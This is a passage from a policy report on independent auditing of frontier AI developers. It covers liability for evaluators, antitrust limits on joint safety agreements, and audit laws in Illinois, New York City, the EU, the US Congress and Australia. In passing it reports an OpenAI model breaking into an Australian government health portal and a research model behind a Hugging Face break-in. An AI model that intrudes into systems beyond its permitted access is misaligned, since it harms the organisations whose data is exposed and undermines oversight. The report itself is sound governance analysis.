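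Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take every necessary step once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of when patients could claim damages to each country's law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

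French courts were eventually more sympathetic to the claimants. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it as well.

An AI evaluator takes a similar risk in an AAL-1 audit, which relies largely on the developer's word. Its contract should let it widen the audit as soon as something looks wrong, and check the developer's claims against records that are hard to fake, such as logs from the servers that customers use. The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. AI evaluators should visit much more often, because developers change their models every few months.

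### When an evaluator faces a huge claim

Suppose an evaluator approves a chatbot's safeguards, and a criminal then uses the chatbot to attack 200 hospitals. The patients who die probably never heard of the audit, so a claim like Hanberry's would be difficult. Their families could instead claim negligent undertaking, which already appears in one suit against OpenAI. In *Meneely*, the Washington court quoted, but didn't need to apply, a version of the rule under which the client's reliance on the evaluator's work can be enough. The families would argue that the developer released the chatbot because the evaluator had approved its safeguards.

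The evaluator could reply that it tested only what the developer asked it to, that its report said so, and that the developer would have released the chatbot anyway. No American court appears to have decided such a case.

If the damages were $2 billion and a jury put 5% of the blame on the evaluator, its share would be $100 million, almost six times METR's grant from the Audacious Project. In California, defendants owe only their own share of damages for pain and suffering and similar harms, but each can owe the full amount of economic losses such as medical bills. If the developer went bankrupt, the evaluator might have to pay the developer's share of the economic losses too.

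A large auditor is better able to survive a claim. Accenture could pay damages that would destroy METR, but it would also have far more revenue to lose by offending its client, Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, puts Accenture's fee for evaluating the company at $1 billion over five years.

Legal proceedings can hurt a non-profit even when nobody accuses it of anything. The Federal Trade Commission plans to compel testimony from METR in its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central. Preparing that testimony would take METR's few senior researchers away from testing models.

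### Indemnities, insurance and legal protection

The easiest way to protect an evaluator is an indemnity, a promise by the developer to pay the evaluator's legal costs and any damages. Without one, a small evaluator might refuse the most important audits, or fill its reports with so many caveats that nobody could use them.

If a developer fully indemnifies its evaluator, the evaluator becomes less independent. It has less reason to be careful, since the developer will pay for its mistakes. It also has a stake in the developer's survival, because a bankrupt developer can't keep the promise. If the developer controls the legal defence too, it may stop the evaluator from telling the court about the developer's own failings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't treat accountants as independent if their client has promised to cover the cost of the accountants' own negligence.

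A narrower indemnity would avoid most of these problems. The developer could cover the evaluator's losses when the developer had lied or withheld records, and pay for lawyers if someone sued the evaluator over an honest report. The evaluator would remain responsible for its own carelessness. The developer should not be able to cancel the indemnity after a critical finding.

Insurance is better for independence, because the money comes from a company with no interest in the audit's result, but it is hard to get enough of it. A policy that pays up to $20 million covers only a fifth of a $100 million judgment. Developers could pay the premiums through a common pool, but that wouldn't help if no insurer were willing to sell a larger policy.

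Legislators could limit the liability of careful evaluators. Germany, for example, caps what auditors of listed companies owe for ordinary negligence at €16 million. Legislators could also make evaluators liable only if they act in bad faith, as the dissent in *Snyder* suggests. The Future Society, in comments quoted by NTIA, warned that making auditors carry all the liability would wrongly assume that they know how to test for novel risks. It preferred to divide liability among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and auditors.

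Protecting evaluators from lawsuits comes at the expense of victims. The best compromise would be a cap on evaluators' liability that applies only if the evaluator followed published methods, disclosed what it hadn't tested and carried a minimum amount of insurance. The cap wouldn't apply to evaluators that lied or ignored clear warnings. The developer, or a fund that developers pay into, should cover losses above the cap. If a state gives developers immunity for passing an audit, it will also need to decide how liable auditors are, because they will become the obvious people to sue.

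Many proposals for an evaluators' "safe harbour" would protect researchers from being sued by developers for testing their models without permission, but would not protect an evaluator whose mistake injured somebody. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where speakers wanted more legal protection for such researchers. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that existing protections cover security testing but may not cover tests for bias or harmful answers.

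### Competitors who write standards together

A company can also sue a standards body for shutting its products out of the market. American antitrust law bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition, and courts normally triple the damages.

Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. An executive at its dominant competitor was vice-chairman of a committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1971 he and the committee's chairman worked on a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman wrote the reply, which implied that such a device was unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff showed it to customers. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing, because the two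 volunteers had used its authority.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on an influential electrical code. Steel companies wanted to keep plastic conduit, which protects electrical wiring, out of the code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and attend its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to give the largest of them the immunity that companies have when they lobby a government.

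An AI standards body that borrows engineers from developers should never let them rule on models made by their employers' competitors. It should also stop developers from paying to bring in many new voters, and should publish the technical reasons for any rule that makes open-weight models harder to release.

Congress reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must weigh the good and bad effects of a qualifying body's work on standards instead of condemning it automatically. If the body has notified the government of that work, it pays only actual damages. The protection also covers the body's use of its standards to check products. But the body needs an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, so a group of three developers probably wouldn't qualify. The act also doesn't protect the companies that take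 part, which could still owe triple damages.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to work together to slow frontier AI progress. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

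Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes. The companies can reply that they praised an essay without agreeing to do what it says.

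Antitrust officials were skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission says everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies don't need an exemption for genuine safety work because the law already allows it (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). OpenAI also saw no need for a waiver to hold safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

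OpenAI and Amodei may both be right, because they were mostly talking about different things. Existing law gives companies plenty of room to share technical warnings or design a test, but much less to agree on when to release a product. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems, but they didn't address agreements on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such agreements as competitors restricting output.

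| What developers agree to do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a new way to break safeguards | Low, if they share only technical details |
| Design a common test, with each developer free to decide what to do about the result | Fairly low, if others can contribute and take the test |
| Release no model that fails the test | Uncertain; it depends on who sets the pass mark and whether the test measures a real danger |
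| Delay all new models for six weeks | High, even if the motive is safety |

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument that competition itself is unsafe. Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court told them to take that argument to Congress. Developers could argue that AI is different because a single disaster could harm millions of people, but relying on this would be a large legal risk.

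Uncertainty about the law can also discourage cooperation that is probably legal. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but Just Security points out that this often takes months. ProMarket notes that the department moved faster for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favourable review letter doesn't rule out later government action or stop customers from suing.

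Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies share information in good faith about specified AI security risks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* lists loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy models. The bill would also protect some agreements to reduce these risks. In September Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

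Congress should protect the exchange of warnings and the design of common tests, and require developers to publish what they agree on. It shouldn't let a few companies decide privately how quickly all of them may release models, because they could use that power to protect their profits as easily as to protect the public. If a delay is necessary, a government can order one, and developers won't need an agreement with their competitors.

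## When governments require audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law that requires frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But a legislature that requires audits still needs somebody to write the auditing standard and somebody to carry out the audits, so compulsory schemes often have the same faults as voluntary ones.

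### How law takes up a voluntary scheme

The gentlest approach is for a government to presume that a company obeys the law if it follows a particular standard. A company can still use a better method, but has to prove that it works. The European Union regulates many products this way, including toys and lifts.

A stricter law makes the standard itself compulsory, so legislators have to specify an edition. Suppose a law requires developers to follow the 2027 edition of a cyber testing standard. By 2029 the tests will probably be too easy, and only the legislature can replace them. If the law requires "the current edition", a private committee can change developers' legal duties without a vote in the legislature. Courts in some American states have struck down such laws for giving away legislative power. The objection would be especially strong if three developers ran the committee and their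 competitors had to obey it.

A government can also license auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, as California plans to do with IVOs. Illinois instead made audits compulsory without naming a detailed standard or creating a licence for auditors.

### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires audits only for large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could therefore train a dangerous model without an audit.

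Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework that covers ten topics, followed it, kept it up to date and reported on its new models. The topics include the danger thresholds the developer uses and the risks from models that only its staff use, so an audit should cover research models like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

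The act doesn't set the thresholds, though. If a developer's framework promises the 300-request test described earlier, an auditor could fail it for running only 200 requests, but the auditor would struggle to fail a developer that promises "appropriate cyber testing". Lawsuits already give developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, and the act's fines for breaking a framework add to it.

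The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Strict limits would leave the auditor with few records for anyone else to check later. The act doesn't mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model, so auditors should write both into their contracts.

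The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. It isn't clear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count as a financial interest. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

The auditor's report must include:

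- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and advice on fixing them
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature

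Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which is more than California's AB 1405 requires. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, although another part of the act assumes they may sometimes hold the full report. An attorney general who suspected a developer had redacted the worst finding might need a court order to see it.

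Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost, so bad publicity would be a bigger risk than the fine for a developer that skipped its audit.

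### Whose auditing standards?

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't define either term. "Generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accounting. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines it as the rules that a board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes for auditing financial statements. An AI auditor can use those rules to plan the work, document evidence and stay independent, but they don't specify how many failed attempts to break a safeguard are enough.

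Accountants also have attestation standards, which cover checks of things other than accounts, such as compliance with a contract. These would fit the Illinois audit better, but they depend on somebody having already supplied clear criteria.

No generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI exist yet. AEF-1 covers the conditions evaluators work under more than the quality of their tests, and the AI Assurance Levels are only a proposal.

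Illinois has about a year to find audit criteria. California's agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the Illinois audits begin, and Illinois officials could recommend them to auditors. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI might offer its own criteria if it launches in time. Otherwise, each developer will agree on a reading of "best practices" with the auditor it is paying, and a judge may be the first to test that reading.

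### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but makes it hard to tell which employers need one. Employers that use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

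The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 15% of women, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.5 for women. The employer can publish that result, keep using the software and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some probably didn't use such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply, because the city's rules limit it to software that plays a dominant part in the decision. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't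 have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32.

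Illinois should avoid the worst of this. It has to watch perhaps half a dozen well-known companies, whose revenue is easier to establish than the weight a manager gives to a piece of software. The pre-enactment version of the bill also required the state to list the large developers that had filed a yearly disclosure statement, so a missing name would be obvious. But Illinois officials could still repeat the city's other mistake, which was to check that paperwork existed without checking whether it was any good.

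### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can do this until formal European standards are ready. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

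Under that chapter, a signatory must test a model itself and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

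The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the offer as well as the explanation.

The requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code, not the Act, which requires testing but not by an independent body. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it could therefore try to meet them with internal tests alone. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code will have to show how they comply by other means and may face more questions.

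Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion, roughly 3,000 times the Illinois limit for a first violation.

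The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, a gap that Illinois tried to close. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for sale, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't apply to it.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft federal law that would make audits compulsory and require auditors to be licensed. Large developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, would have to hire one or more IVOs licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models.

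These IVOs would have a harder job than auditors in Illinois. They would judge whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to an FAQ from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore fail. But somebody would have to decide what is acceptable, a judgement that standards bodies have mostly avoided.

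The sponsors chose private bodies because they consider them more agile than a federal regulator. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would take place twice a year and that the draft shields IVOs from liability. The draft would also allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

According to Roll Call, the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, plus the IVOs' licence fees, but would end the centre's authority three years after enactment. Unless Congress renewed that authority, developers might still need licensed auditors after CAISI, the only body that could license them, had lost its power to do so.

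The draft also faces opposition in Congress. It would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called that a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House Democrats' commission on AI criticised the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors hadn't formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared the next day, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Illinois has prepared for a possible federal law. SB 315 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime, as long as that regime also requires independent audits.

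### Federal testing and private auditors

For now, the federal government tests models without licensing anyone else to do it. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials had already frozen Anthropic's strongest models, and OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

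CAISI has tested models by agreement with developers since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Nobody has published a division of work between it and private auditors, but it would be sensible for the government to test the models and private auditors to examine the companies. Government testers can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which a private auditor can't see, but they learn much less about the company in a 30-day test of one model. A private auditor can spend months on site, interview staff and check whether customers get the version that the government tested.

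Currently, neither side has to tell the other what it found. If CAISI licensed IVOs, it could compare their findings with its own tests and suspend any that kept missing serious problems. That would work like the back-checks in Gujarat, at least for the dangers CAISI tests for.

### Australia

Australia is planning compulsory evaluation after reversing its position twice. In September 2024 the Minister for Industry and Science (2024) released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and began consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Each had ten guardrails, and the two lists were almost identical, so a company that followed the voluntary list would be nearly ready for the mandatory one. They differed mainly in the tenth guardrail, where the voluntary list asked companies to engage with the people their systems affect and the mandatory list would have required a formal assessment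 of whether they complied.

The minister behind the plan, Ed Husic, lost his post in 2025. That December the government dropped the mandatory guardrails (Johnson, 2025) and left the voluntary guidance in place.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already announced in July that Australia would legislate AI standards. On 10 November he and three other ministers added that frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", according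 to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

Officials said Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute would need much more money. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* puts its budget at A$29.9 million over four years, or about US$5 million a year. Five AAL-2 audits would use all of that.

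A parliamentary committee has since recommended embedding evaluators with "employee-like access" and giving the institute more funding. It also suggested that developers training models overseas could comply through the international network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). None of this is law yet. The ministers published no draft bill or start date for the frontier duties, and Albanese said in July that he expected to introduce the wider standards legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

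| Law or plan | Who approves the evaluator | What the evaluator judges | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody in advance | Whether the developer followed the act and its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody in advance | How dangerous the model is | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act | Commission can enforce the Act |
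| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |
| Australian plan | Undecided; the AI Safety Institute may do the work itself | The model's safety | Not specified | No bill yet |

### Preparation or substitute?

Supporters of voluntary schemes say that the schemes make later legislation easier. Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this. Developers began writing them voluntarily in 2023, and many more promised to at the Seoul summit in 2024. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since made much the same document a legal requirement. Legislators could see from the early versions what a framework might contain, and companies that already had a framework found it hard to call the requirement impossible.

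Critics say that companies offer voluntary schemes to avoid legislation, and there is experimental evidence that this works. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that American voters, environmental activists and government officials were less keen on strict regulation after being told about companies' fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The White House accord, which most of the leading American developers signed, is close to that description. However, the experiments measured what people said they wanted, not what legislatures did, and California and Illinois both passed laws in 2026 despite years of voluntary commitments.

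A voluntary scheme can also remove most of a problem and make the rest seem less urgent for years, as happened with phone chargers in the EU. In 2009 the main makers of mobile phones promised the European Commission that they would adopt a common charger. The number of charger types fell from about 30 to three, but Apple kept its own connector by offering an adaptor. The EU did not pass a law until 2022, and it took effect for phones at the end of 2024.

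The developers' positions differ more than their shared commitments suggest. Anthropic has mostly treated voluntary practice as a model for future law. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it argued that without legal requirements, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It later supported SB 813 and asked for a federal agency that could block releases. Anthropic benefits if its competitors have to pay for precautions it already takes, but its argument about competition would hold even without that benefit.

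OpenAI has been more willing to offer voluntary agreements in place of state rules. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. This would have saved developers from proving the same thing several times. But companies can usually leave a voluntary agreement, and CAISI had no power to punish companies that left. A state should accept such an agreement only while the company is following it and state officials can see the results.

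Trade associations generally prefer voluntary schemes. BSA says that auditing methods are too immature for a state scheme, and some industry groups opposed the audits in SB 315, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The objection is fair for 2026 because there are no accepted auditing standards, but it is weaker for 2028. Without a mandate, few people will pay to develop auditing methods for customers who may never need them. A law that takes effect in 18 months creates demand for audits and leaves some time to develop the methods.

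Australia's experience suggests that the date matters more than intentions. Husic meant the voluntary standard as preparation, but the government had passed no law requiring the next stage, so a new minister could drop that stage without repealing anything. The government proposed compulsory evaluation again only about eleven months later, after a break-in, and companies could have spent that time getting ready.

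A legislature that wants to start with a voluntary scheme should therefore pass the law for the compulsory stage at the same time. For example, the law could require annual audits from 2029 unless, by then, every large developer has published two independent audits and fixed every important problem they found. Developers that intend to keep their voluntary commitments would lose little under such a law, and any others that wanted to avoid audits would have to lobby openly for its repeal.
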